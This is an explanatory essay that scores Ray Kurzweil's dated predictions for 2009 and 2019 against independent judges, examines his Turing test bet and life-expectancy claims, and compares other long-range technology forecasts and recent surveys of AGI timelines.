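Kurzweil never defined a year of progress precisely enough for anyone to count one, but he did make hundreds of concrete predictions with dates. Most come from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. By his own count, 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 were correct or nearly correct. The lowest independent score, for a different list of his predictions, is 7 per cent.

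### What counts as a prediction

Kurzweil first counted 108 predictions for 2009 in the book, and later 147. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, split the same material into 172 statements for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), in which volunteers judged them. How a scorer divides the text affects the result. In one passage, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true. The passage therefore scores 50 per cent if it is counted as two predictions, but zero if it is counted as one.

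Vague wording makes predictions harder to score. At a conference in 2005, Kurzweil said that "by 2010 computers will disappear". The science journalist John Rennie examined the remark in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). Taken literally, it was wrong. If it meant only that phones and other small devices would take over many of a computer's functions, it ruled out almost nothing, because that was already happening when Kurzweil spoke. BlackBerry and Treo phones had been on sale since 2002.

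Words such as "common" and "routinely" are also open to interpretation. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing music players worn on sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, though most readers in 1999 would have expected computers built into the clothing itself.

A few statements are too obscure to grade. In the discussion of Armstrong's 2020 call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a reader quoted a sentence about how employees' own learning complicated some issue and asked what Kurzweil was talking about.

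Other predictions are so safe that Kurzweil deserves little credit for them. The prediction for 2019 that judges rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong told his judges to ignore how obvious a prediction seemed, since many things look obvious only in hindsight. The instruction is sensible, but it means the percentage of correct predictions doesn't measure how much skill they required.

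### Kurzweil's score and his critics

Early in 2010, Kurzweil reported that 89 of his 108 predictions were entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", a combined 94 per cent. By October he had recounted, and in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) he called 115 of 147 predictions correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The widely quoted success rate of 86 per cent includes both the correct and the essentially correct predictions.

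Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years. He considered this fair because the book gave predictions by decade. But the passage he was scoring begins "It is now 2009". If the 12 predictions he put in this category are not counted as correct, his score is 78 per cent.

Kurzweil also accused his critics of selecting his failures. One of them had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out nearly all the rest. The objection is fair, and it applies to Rennie's article too. A critic who chooses the examples can show that some of Kurzweil's verdicts are too generous, but not what his overall score should be. Alex Knapp also reviewed the 2009 predictions for Forbes and, according to The New Atlantis, found most of them wrong.

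Rennie also complained that Kurzweil's clearest successes were not very original. Admirers often credit him with foreseeing the public internet in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. But the French government had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals since 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to buy tickets, exchange messages and look up phone numbers.

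Kurzweil still deserves some credit. The 1987 newspaper article that Rennie cites for the French figures also reported that the same vision had failed in the United States, so informed people disagreed about whether it would spread. The number of people with internet access grew from about 2 million in 1990 to 124 million by 2000.

High scores are not unusual when forecasters grade themselves. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist reported that 66 per cent of his own forecasts from the 1990s were correct and 22 per cent essentially correct, for a total of 88 per cent, slightly more than Kurzweil's.

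### Independent judges

Armstrong recruited nine volunteers through Reddit and LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss reasoning and AI. As he explained in *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, each volunteer received the 172 statements in a different random order and rated them from 1 for true to 5 for false. They gave 531 verdicts, about three per statement. One volunteer rated the whole list, while another stopped after ten. Armstrong allowed Kurzweil's predictions until 2011 to come true, but he told the judges not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt.

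A separate group on Youtopia, a website for volunteers, rated 171 of the same statements and was harsher. These raters could choose which statements to rate, and most statements received only one rating.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four people gave 3,078 verdicts, about 29 per statement. The table shows the 2019 results, from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, alongside those for 2009.

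| Assessment | Judges | Correct, true or weakly true | Partially correct or undecided | Wrong, false or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 147 predictions for 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong, 172 statements for 2009 | 9 volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia, 171 statements for 2009 | separate volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong, 105 statements for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

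The 2019 verdicts were also more emphatic. Judges called 52 per cent of the statements plainly false and only 12 per cent plainly true.

The judges agreed moderately well. Armstrong measured agreement by the standard deviation of the ratings for each statement, which averaged 0.97. Complete agreement would give 0, an even spread over all five answers would give 1.4, and a split into half "true" and half "false" would give 2. The judges disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread by 2019 that a student's lack of a computer was rarely a problem. With so many judges per statement, one person's quirks would hardly affect the total, but a shared habit, such as interpreting the statements strictly, would.

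Armstrong considered even a 30 per cent success rate much better than chance, because the predictions were specific and most random guesses about the future would fail. He could not say how much better, since nobody had asked other people in 1999 to forecast the same things. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh judged Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good but his own assessment of them very inaccurate.

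### Why the totals differ so much

The software engineer Dan Luu was stricter than any of these judges. For *Futurist predictions* (2022), he graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions as it stood when the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis cited it in an article praising the predictions' accuracy. Luu found 7 per cent of them accurate.

Luu objected to counting "weakly true" predictions as successes, because a prediction that is not fully true is false as written. Counting them as failures would by itself halve the 2019 score, from 24 to 12 per cent.

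Requiring every part of a prediction to be right lowers the score further. If each part independently has a 42 per cent chance of being right, the rate Armstrong's volunteers found for 2009, a three-part prediction is entirely right 7 per cent of the time (0.42³ = 0.074). This matches Luu's figure by coincidence, because he used a different list and the parts of a prediction are seldom independent, but the same record could produce both scores.

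Kurzweil and the volunteers differ mainly over what his words meant. He predicted that in 2009 displays built into eyeglasses "are also used", and he marked this correct because some US Army units had them and a few companies sold them. He pointed out that he had not called them common. He defended several other predictions by showing that a product existed somewhere. Volunteers who did not know about these products would have marked him down unfairly, but those who did could still conclude that readers in 1999 would have expected more than a niche product.

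Armstrong suggested that the volunteers judge a prediction by whether someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. By that standard, the volunteers' reading is better than Kurzweil's, because a company that planned for a mass market in display glasses by 2009 would have lost its money.

The percentages also count related predictions separately. All the judges agreed that five of the statements for 2019 were false, and all five concerned lifelike virtual images or artificial touch. Kurzweil's one mistake about how quickly virtual reality would improve therefore counted against him at least five times. Likewise, one correct assumption about smaller computers earned him several hits for 2009.

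On a reasonable reading, about 30 to 40 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 came true, and about a quarter of those for 2019.

### Six predictions in his own words

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 computers would "routinely include wireless technology to plug into the ever-present worldwide network." He was clearly right, since practically every new laptop had Wi-Fi by then. The forecast was not trivial, because the book came out months before Apple launched the first mass-market laptop designed for wireless networking.

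Kurzweil's prediction that "the majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition" correctly anticipated the technology but overestimated how much people would use it. Before 2009, dictation software had reached 99.5 per cent accuracy in a newspaper reviewer's test, and in December 2009 a dictation app became one of the most popular free apps for the iPhone. But people kept typing, and mostly still do. Kurzweil rated the prediction partially correct. In a later chapter, he cited the same software when he gave himself full credit for predicting that writers would use voice-activated word processing.

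Kurzweil predicted that "translating telephone technology", which converts a caller's speech into another language, would be "commonly used" by 2009. He conceded that nobody could buy such a product in June of that year. Translation apps appeared within months, and he argued that they were popular enough to count, but they were mainly for face-to-face conversation. The prediction came true about fifteen years late, when Samsung added live translation of ordinary phone calls to its phones in 2024 and Apple followed in 2025.

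Kurzweil's prediction that "warfare is dominated by unmanned intelligent airborne devices" was also early. He marked it correct because American drones were flying over Afghanistan and Pakistan, but crewed aircraft still dropped most of the bombs in Afghanistan. By 2025, Ukrainian officials attributed most casualties in their war with Russia to drones, although people steered most of those drones remotely. Kurzweil also marked as essentially correct his 1999 prediction that people would generally be far from the scene of battle, but in Ukraine infantry stayed in the trenches even after drones became the dominant weapon.

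Kurzweil's prediction for 2009 was that "accelerating returns from the advance of computer technology have resulted in continued economic expansion." This was a clear miss, as the American economy shrank by about 2.5 per cent that year in its worst recession since the 1930s. Output was still about a fifth larger than in 1999, but it grows over nearly every decade, so counting that as a success would make the prediction uninformative about computers.

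Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 "the all-enveloping tactile environment" would be "widely available and fully convincing," and all of Armstrong's judges called the prediction false. It is still false, because although virtual reality headsets have improved a great deal, nothing on the market gives the whole body a convincing sense of touch.

### Early far more often than late

When Kurzweil was wrong, the predicted change nearly always arrived later than he said or not at all. Occasionally he was a little too cautious. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

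Kurzweil's computing predictions have usually been closer than his others. He expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine was about eight times too slow, and IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012. One critic called the prediction "laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years. Both were describing the same gap, because an eightfold shortfall takes three years to close when speed doubles every year. His formula for the price of computing missed by more, and by 2025 real chips were eight or nine years behind it.

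Within computing, his predictions about software have held up better than those about materials. He correctly predicted in 1999 that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019, which few people would have predicted then. He was wrong to expect the same of genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by imitating natural selection. The carbon nanotube circuits he expected have not replaced silicon.

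Kurzweil's errors were larger on health and daily life. Rennie's examples of his predictions for 2009 include a sharp reduction in cancer, but the age-adjusted American death rate from cancer fell by only about 14 per cent between 1999 and 2009, partly because people smoked less. Kurzweil's book also contains a passage he could have cited if cancer deaths did not fall sharply. In a dialogue, a character from the future tells him that new drugs have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he replies that he had not been willing to predict that.

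Kurzweil expected students to work by voice and stylus on computers weighing less than a pound, with software doing most of the teaching while teachers attended to motivation and well-being. Tablets of about that weight soon arrived, but teachers continued to do most of the teaching. Armstrong did not break down his totals by subject, so the contrast between computing and daily life is based only on individual cases like these.

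### Does coming true late change the verdict?

Several failed predictions for 2019 look more accurate now. Kurzweil wrote that people would be "beginning to have relationships with automated personalities". The AI companion app Replika already had users in 2019, but such relationships were rare. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media use, 72 per cent of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion.

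Two other failed predictions came true in 2020, when the pandemic moved most meetings and most contact between teachers and students online. Schools largely returned to in-person contact once the pandemic eased. A scorer would have marked these predictions false in 2019, true in 2020 and false again in 2023.

Such cases do not change the 2019 verdicts, because the judges were asked about 2019. They matter more for what to expect next. Kurzweil's picture of 2019 should fit 2029 if he is right about what will happen but ten years too early, or 2039 if change takes twice as long as he expects. Armstrong suggested checking the list again in both years.

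The cases above do not support a single correction to Kurzweil's dates; any correction would have to depend on the kind of prediction. Of the developments he forecast in 1999 for 2009, the supercomputer took 13 years instead of ten, translated phone calls took about 25, and dictation has not replaced typing after 27.

His predictions also tend to score better when they are checked later. Most of them are that some technology will exist or spread, and once such a prediction comes true, it usually stays true. His score would therefore rise over time even if he had chosen the dates at random.

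### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil's best-known prediction, and the one with the clearest rules, is that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In 2002 he and Mitch Kapor staked $20,000 on it, with the winnings going to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor argued that human thought depends on having a body, emotions and a life of experience, and doubted that a machine could learn to imitate all of this from what people had written.

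*A wager on the Turing test* (2002) leaves the detailed procedure to a committee. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a question on a forecasting website, quotes the main rules. Three judges each interview four candidates by text message, one computer and three people the judges do not know. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours.

To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Even a machine that nobody could tell from a person could fail a single trial, because it would finish in the top two of four only about half the time, or somewhat more often since ties count in its favour.

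Other researchers have run much shorter tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had 284 people each take part in a series of five-minute conversations. A judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the person 73 per cent of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time, when the systems had instructions to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang.

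A perfect imitation would win half the time, so judges found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real people. Without instructions to play a character, it won only 36 per cent of the time. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Judges identified GPT-4.5 in character only 27 per cent of the time, well below that limit.

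The wager is much more demanding. Its judges have two hours with each candidate instead of five minutes, and can prepare difficult questions, return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. A system with an independent 73 per cent chance of convincing each judge would convince at least two of three about 82 per cent of the time, but a 36 per cent chance per judge would reduce that to about 30 per cent. The five-minute results give little idea of how much the longer expert questioning would lower the chance per judge.

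Kurzweil has rejected easier tests before, even when their results favoured him. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil talked to the program, found it lacking and published the transcript. He expected a long period of doubtful claims before a machine really passed.

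By Kurzweil's own criteria, the prediction is still open but much more plausible than it was in 2019. In his 2024 book, he named memory for context, common sense and social interaction as the main remaining weaknesses of AI systems. Current systems can take in several books' worth of text at once, and the longest time horizon METR has measured is 16 hours or more. But Kurzweil set no threshold for any of the three, so nobody can say when a system has overcome them. He also noted that a machine would have to hide how much it knows to pass for a person.

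Forecasters mostly expect Kurzweil to win his wager. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and 525 of them gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance. On a related question about a long, adversarial test with informed judges, the median date was May 2029, with a range from late 2026 to 2033. That median implies only slightly better than even odds of a pass before 2030, so the 85 per cent may partly reflect hopes that the wager's committee will be lenient.

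Kurzweil's general record does not settle the matter either. His predicted dates have usually been too early, which counts against 2029. But the bet is about what software can do, the area where his record is best, and winning it does not require people to change how they live or work.

In a film Kurzweil made about the singularity, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He wrote in 2010 that Kapor would then win their bet, but that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because his critics expect the test to take centuries if a machine ever passes it. This is a reasonable reply to those critics, but Kurzweil started forecasting because inventions fail when their timing is wrong, and a four-year error can matter a great deal for that purpose.

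### The receding date for longer lives

Kurzweil's predictions about life expectancy have been less accurate. In the 2001 essay, he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human lifespans every year and would be adding more than a year "within ten years", or by 2011. After that, the average person's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking with age. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, and in 2026 he gave 2032.

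Luu observed that the predicted date was slipping by more than a year per year. That was true from 2001 to 2016, when it slipped 18 years in 15. Over the next ten years it slipped only three, so the date was six years away in 2026, compared with 13 in 2016.

The starting figure was already too high. Luu found that American life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years per year around 2001, and by 0.1 in longer-lived groups. The worldwide figure was 0.3, mostly because poorer countries were reducing early deaths, which is weak evidence of how fast the oldest people's lives can lengthen.

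Kurzweil's own estimates show no acceleration either. He put the yearly gain at almost six months in 2001 and at about four months in 2026. The gain apparently shrank over those 25 years, and it would have to triple in the next six to reach twelve months by 2032.

Kurzweil has said he means remaining life expectancy, not life expectancy at birth, but the figures for remaining life expectancy do not support his forecast either. An American aged 65 could expect to live another 17.6 years in 2000 and 19.5 years in 2023, a gain of about one month per year. AI may speed up the search for new drugs, but a drug usually spends six years or more in clinical trials, so most treatments that could be in wide use by 2032 would already have to be in trials.

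## How other long-range forecasts scored, and what forecasters expect now

Independent judges rated fewer than half of Kurzweil's dated predictions as correct. Several other sets of long-range technology forecasts have also come true less than half the time and, like his, were most accurate about computers.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. It listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. After that deadline, Albright had eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities judge the list for the paper *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002).

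The judges rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 2 meaning a good prediction that had come true. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent were. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

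Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were right, but fewer than half were right in every other field. The economist John Kay noticed the same contrast in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He pointed out that anyone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large area where they would have expected too little.

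Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considered whether they meant that nearly all 100 innovations would come true, and found some evidence in their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances between 17 and 83 per cent. If they thought every item on the first list was more likely than that, they must have given each one a chance above 83 per cent.

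Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent is not directly comparable with Kurzweil's scores, because they allowed 33 years for each innovation to appear and some of their entries were broad, such as "multiple applications" for lasers. Kurzweil described life in particular years, which is harder. But Kahn and Wiener also did best in computing without using his law, which weakens the argument that his better results there support it.

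Older forecasts did no better. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what followed and found that less than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists predicted their own fields no better than anyone else did. Forecasters were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technologies than the technologies themselves, which counts against Kurzweil's claim that social effects arrive on schedule.

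### Military technology

Forecasts of military technology have scored much higher. In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, many writers predicted what weapons and equipment armies would have by about 2020. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected such forecasts, on subjects from unmanned systems to missiles, and judged their overall accuracy "quite high". A later summary for NATO, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), put it at 76 per cent or better, depending on what counts as accurate.

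They chose a horizon of 20 to 30 years because armed forces need one that long. Kott explains in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that a major weapons programme often takes about two decades from concept to first use, and the science behind it can take another ten years or more.

The high score is partly due to an easier test. These forecasts were about which technologies would appear by 2020, whereas Kurzweil often predicted that ordinary people would be using a technology. His prediction of displays in eyeglasses would score much better if the displays only had to exist. Armed forces can also make their own planners' forecasts come true by paying for the predicted equipment.

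Kott and Perconti also had an interest in the result. They were chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory, and they concluded that such forecasts could help in managing long-term research. A separate team should repeat the work, though this interest does not show that they scored the forecasts wrongly. They also found that forecasts about gathering and processing information scored very differently from the rest, so a single average hides this difference.

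In 2012, Carie Mullins completed a broader study for the US defence department, covering forecasts about many technologies. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the design. The study used only forecasts that named a technology, an event and a time frame, such as a forecast that driverless vehicles would do a defined supply job by a given year. It excluded statements like "Robotics will become more important". To compare the forecasts, the analysts recorded nine attributes of each, including its method, field and time horizon.

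In a review of past forecasts, *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) reports that short-term forecasts generally did better than long-term ones, and quantitative forecasts did better than qualitative ones. For example, in a 1995 textbook, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020). Forecasts of general machine intelligence, for which no comparable rating exists, have done much worse.

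Quantitative forecasts may have scored better partly because of what people choose to measure. Forecasters can extend a curve only where someone has kept records for years, and the subjects with such records tend to change steadily. Qualitative forecasts of those subjects might have done just as well.

### Why so few forecasts can be scored

Luke Muehlhauser looked for long-range forecasts that could show how far ahead people can predict, and found few worth scoring. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he wrote that he had found no study of a large and varied collection of such forecasts that was free of serious problems.

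The most common problem in scoring old forecasts is vague wording. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran one of the first large forecasting studies. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. The 1964 forecasts that Muehlhauser discusses include "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 and a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The data store forecast came true early if "wide access" means access for thousands of people, but decades late if it means billions.

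The errors in the panel's clearer forecasts varied widely in size. The panel expected automatic translation in the early 1970s and controlled fusion power in the 1980s. Useful translation software took about three decades longer, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

Most forecasters also do not say how sure they are. Getting half of a list right is a good result for someone who gave each item a 50 per cent chance, but a poor one for someone who gave each item 90 per cent. Most studies lack a rival set of guesses from the same year, which would show how hard the questions were.

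Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up study from Mullins in 2018, but advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it. Mullins's team treated every forecast as a guess about when something would first happen, which can distort the score of a forecast about an amount. In 1980, for example, one source predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4 per cent too high. Treated as a date, it was three years early, because the population passed 6.35 billion in about 2003. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the team's method for estimating how well random guesses would have done.

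### What Tetlock's experts could foresee

Political forecasts provide better evidence about forecasting horizons because the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected them before the events, with probabilities attached. In a study that ended in 2003, he asked 284 experts more than 27,000 questions on topics such as elections, coups and economic growth. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011), a paper on defence planning, quotes his finding of "few signs that expertise translates into greater ability" to forecast well.

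The experts struggled to beat informed people from other fields and simple rules such as "nothing will change", but they did beat random guessing. Most of the original questions covered five years or less, so they could not show how accurate forecasts are beyond that. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) makes both points in rejecting two common readings of the results, that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts and that nobody can see beyond five years.

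The newer paper scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. One set was about which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, and the other was about which borders would change. Tetlock's team used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the result. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better. The table gives average scores across all time horizons. The second column shows what a person would score by always stating the true average frequency, which nobody knew at the time.

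| Subject | Always stating the true average | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | about 0.08 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.13 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation had a clear advantage over other forecasters, but specialists in borders had none. Errors also grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. For the same work, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports the chance that a forecaster rated an event that happened as likelier than one that did not. For 25-year nuclear forecasts, this was 97 per cent for specialists and 89 per cent for others, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

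These results come from only 47 forecasters, 15 of them nuclear specialists, who made their judgements quickly. Tetlock's team also deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and have known candidates. In 1988, for example, informed people already knew that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to become a nuclear power. The nearest equivalent in technology is a forecast about an existing product with a long record, such as solar panels. The inventions that followed the internet were different, because nobody had a list of candidates for them beforehand.

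### Do forecasters expect breakthroughs in their own lifetimes?

Critics sometimes explain dates like Kurzweil's by the forecaster's age. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates they predicted matched when they would turn 70. Kevin Kelly later proposed the "Maes–Garreau law", named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Under this law, people tend to predict that favourable breakthroughs will happen at the last moment when they could still live to see them.

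In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* used 95 dated predictions of human-level AI to test whether forecasters tend to expect it near the end of their own lives. The predictions didn't fit that pattern, since the dates fell both well before and well after the forecasters' expected deaths. More than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing.

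Kurzweil's dates only partly fit the law. He was born in 1948, and when he published the 2029 prediction in 1999, an average American man of his age could expect to live until the late 2020s. He would be 97 in 2045. But he also expects medicine to extend his life indefinitely, so he could predict a breakthrough for almost any year and still expect to see it. Even if a forecaster's hopes explain why he chose a date, the date may still be right.

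### A century of progress in ten years

The historian Henry Adams calculated when acceleration would transform the world long before Kurzweil did. In 1904 he proposed a "Law of Acceleration", based on the growth of coal mining. Fisher and Severini describe how he extended it to human thought and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams thought that coal output doubled every ten years, the same doubling time that Kurzweil later gave for progress. At that pace, output would have grown more than five-thousandfold between 1900 and 2024, but it grew about elevenfold.

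Several recent forecasts resemble Kurzweil's but depend on a particular event, the arrival of AI that can do research. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted a "compressed 21st century", in which biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. That period would begin only when what he calls powerful AI arrives, meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks and run in millions of copies. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

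Amodei settled on a speed-up of about tenfold, rather than a hundredfold or more, because research needs more than intelligence. Cells take time to grow, clinical trials take years, and some data do not exist yet. His forecasts for economic development and politics were more cautious.

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse made a wider claim, about technology in general, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argued that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade or less. Their main reason was the growth in research effort. They estimated that the research effort AI systems could supply was growing more than twentyfold a year, while the human research workforce grew by about 4 per cent a year. Once AI supplied as much research effort as humans, the total would start to grow at close to the AI rate.

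The argument is strongest for work that is mostly thinking. Twenty times the effort may produce far less than twenty times the results if ideas get harder to find, or if laboratories and factories cannot keep up.

For these forecasts to come true, progress would have to accelerate much faster than Kurzweil's law predicts. If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every decade, the next ten years will bring only about 14 years of progress at today's rate. To bring 100 years of progress, the rate would have to double about every two years and end the decade at roughly 37 times its starting level.

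Measured from 2000, however, the two views describe similar futures. On Kurzweil's curve, the rate of progress reaches ten times its 2000 level in 2033, and the decade from 2028 to 2038 contains about 100 years of progress at the 2000 rate. The views differ on when the acceleration starts. Kurzweil's curve requires it to be well under way already, but economic data do not show this. Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse can accept those data because they expect the acceleration to start with AI.

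In September 2026, a group of more than 20 researchers was more cautious. It included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That forecast is about what AI systems can do, and gives little indication of how much faster technology as a whole would then advance.

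### What AI researchers expect

Respondents to the largest survey on these questions gave such an acceleration roughly even odds once AI is good enough. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the survey, conducted in late 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. It defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to assume that no major disruption held science back.

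In one question, respondents judged the argument that a feedback loop, with AI doing nearly all research and development, would make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave this argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly right, the same as in 2016 and 2022. The median estimate of the chance of explosive progress was 20 per cent within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 80 per cent within thirty years.

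These chances apply only once the machines exist, and the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2047. Multiplying this by an even chance of a rapid speed-up gives a roughly one-in-four chance that progress will have become ten times faster by about 2052. Kurzweil expects the transformation by 2045 and treats it as practically certain.

The researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the next one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys.

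The answers also depended heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made of tasks, so the dates for tasks and occupations should be close, but the median for occupations was 2116, almost seventy years after the 2047 date for tasks. The 2047 date is itself an average of two quite different answers. People asked to name the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent put it 17 years away on average, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

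Only 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and knowledge of AI does not make someone a good forecaster. The survey's dates are too unstable to plan around, so it is most useful as evidence that people in the field take a tenfold acceleration seriously.

### Newer forecasts and their definitions

Later forecasts range from the late 2020s to around 2050, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things.

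| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | A machine passes a demanding Turing test; also AGI | 2029 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system passes a set of tests in conversation, language, mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and controls a robot that assembles a model car | October 2032 |
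| Grace and colleagues (2023) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | AI outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, questioned its panel in April and May 2026. Its superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) sets the bar at an AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in each of those occupations.

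The institute's dates also apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median panelist gave that an 80 per cent chance. If it happens, the even-odds date for AGI is 2050. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40 per cent (half of 80), and their overall even-odds date is later than 2050.

Metaculus users expect general AI much sooner, but they choose to take part and may be unusually interested in the subject. Around 2020 they put the first general AI system about fifty years away. By 2025 their median forecast had dropped to the early 2030s, and it has stayed there. The forecasting question also has a robot requirement, which could delay that date even if a system could already do most office work.

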